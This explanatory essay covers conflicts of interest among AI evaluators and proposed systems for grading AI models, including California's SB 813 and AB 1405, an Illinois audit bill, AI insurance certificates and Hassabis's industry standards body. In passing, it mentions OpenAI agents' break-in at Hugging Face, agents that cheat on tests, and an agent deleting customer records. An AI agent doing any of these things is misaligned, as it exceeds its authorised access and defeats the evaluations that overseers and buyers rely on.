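Some of the people who test AI models already depend on the companies that make them. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's involvement only after it had announced a record score in December 2024. Scale AI publishes rankings of AI models, including Meta's, and Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025.

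Free access to a company's models can also tie an evaluator to that company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR also relied on a model from the same family that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this softened the findings, but an evaluator that needs so much help from the company it is investigating can't easily do the work without that company's goodwill.

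The AI Safety Index has begun asking companies about such ties. These answers are self-reported too, so they help mainly when a company admits something or when an evaluator's own accounts can confirm it. Gray Swan needs its independence policy because it sells security services to AI developers and also publishes how often their agents cheat. The credit rating agencies also had conflict-of-interest codes before the crisis. A policy would reassure buyers more if Gray Swan listed its paying customers beside their results and let an outsider rerun a sample of the tests.

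Nonprofit graders can have a different conflict. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for particular laws, including a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so a company can lose marks in its Safety Index for opposing a law the institute supports. This bias would make grades too harsh, whereas fees tend to make them too generous. Donations can also create a conflict. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, long before he founded xAI, although xAI's F suggests that the gift has not made the institute more lenient toward the company.

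One remedy is to fund evaluators so that none depends on a single developer. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed doing this with government money or pooled funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Pooling removes the threat that one company will take its business elsewhere. It helps less if the whole industry wants gentler tests and can cut the pool, and developers can still shop for a lenient evaluator unless someone else assigns one.

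### What could follow from a result

A grade can change behavior even if the public never reads it, as long as a contract refers to it or an insurer or regulator uses it. The table compares the main proposals and laws.

| Route | Who pays | What the public would see | What the result affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The assessed company, if it hires an assessor | Assessors' methods, no results | Possibly a lawsuit |
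| California AB 1405 | The audited company | A list of auditors, no results | Compliance with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary of audit findings | Compliance with state law |
| Insurers' certificates | The company seeking cover | A pass, but not a failure | Insurance |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | Not stated | Eventually, release in the US |

### California's two laws

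Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a process for approving "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an assessor may charge the company it assesses market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. This prevents the most direct form of the credit rating problem, in which a grader earns more for a better grade. But a developer can still choose its assessor and switch to another the next year, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient.

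SB 813 would not publish grades or pass/fail results. Approved organizations would have to report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on any model. No company would have to hire one, and under its terms the law would not be a state endorsement of any AI system. The clearest reward for taking part would come in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard would be relevant but not conclusive. The text refers to the audit having taken place, not to its findings.

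An earlier version of the law came closer to a public grade. It would have created a commission to write two standards, one for meeting the law and an "advanced" one for systems that went well beyond it. Buyers could have seen which products did more than comply, much as Energy Star identifies more efficient refrigerators. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance and every other field. The final law has neither the commission nor the two tiers.

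From January 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who sells an audit of whether a company's AI controls meet state law to register with the state, according to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state will publish each auditor's qualifications and procedures. The audited company will receive a report listing the findings and what the auditor could not examine, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. As of July 2026, California had not yet passed a law requiring an independent AI audit, so the register may cover few audits at first.

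Its rules on independence are stricter than those in SB 813. Auditors may not review their own work or audit a company in which they have a compromising interest, though reasonable fees are allowed. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. That omission matters because credit analysts who later went to work for a company they rated had given it inflated ratings before they left, according to *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016).

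A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026 goes further on publication. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and post a high-level summary of the findings on their websites. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, which is close to a pass-or-fail grade. But a company can easily write its summary in reassuring language, and compliance with a law about safety plans doesn't measure how a model behaves.

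### Purchasing and insurance

A government can make a grade matter by refusing to buy anything below a certain level. American law requires federal agencies to buy Energy Star or similarly efficient products where they exist. FedRAMP likewise approves cloud services for federal use, but it publishes a list of approved products instead of grades, and the provider usually hires and pays the assessor.

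Federal rules for buying AI create no public safety rating. The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions have agencies deal with performance, data and privacy through contract terms. A rule that tied purchases to grades could have a large effect, because one buyer would choose for thousands of staff. It would also make reaching the cutoff more valuable. If a B were the minimum for federal contracts, a developer with a C would gain far more from finding a lenient assessor than from making its model slightly safer.

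Insurers have a better reason than credit rating agencies to want an accurate rating, because they pay when it is wrong. The agencies collected their fees whether or not the bonds defaulted. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI agents, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 that combines an audit with repeated technical tests. Companies that meet the standard get a certificate they can show to customers, but those that fail need not tell anyone, so the public would see only passes. The startup is also tied to an AI developer, because a co-founder of Anthropic is among its investors.

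An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. With a $50 million limit, it has a strong reason to prevent an agent from deleting a customer's records, but a $50 billion disaster would cost it no more than a $50 million one. Insurance ratings are therefore likely to be most useful for frequent, moderate losses and least useful for the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies instead of covering it.

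### A standards body for the largest developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most capable AI models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, a private organization that polices American brokers under the SEC's supervision. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggests that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

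That would be a pass-or-fail result with a large penalty for failing. The essay does not say whether the body would publish its results. Buyers could infer that a model on sale had passed, but not by how much. The plan's only public label, "Frontier Lab", would go to companies whose models reach certain benchmark scores. Hassabis expects the label to carry "significant prestige", but a company would earn it by building a capable model rather than a safe one.

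Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the body's funding, which would pay for skilled staff and computing power. The body would have some protection against pressure from its funders, because developers could not choose among rival assessors and the body would eventually write its own secret tests. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the board. Early reports said the SEC would oversee the body, and Fortune (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise such an organization.

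By September the plan no longer included a government supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies intend to set up the body themselves by early 2027, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has announced what powers it would have or whether it would publish results. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the industry because the law requires brokers to be members. Without a similar law, an AI developer that failed a test could release the model anyway or leave the body.

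On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House agreement that includes independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House also has its own framework for vetting models before release. It discussed the framework with developers in August but does not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). If it keeps to that plan, customers will not know what a vetted model was tested for or how well it did.
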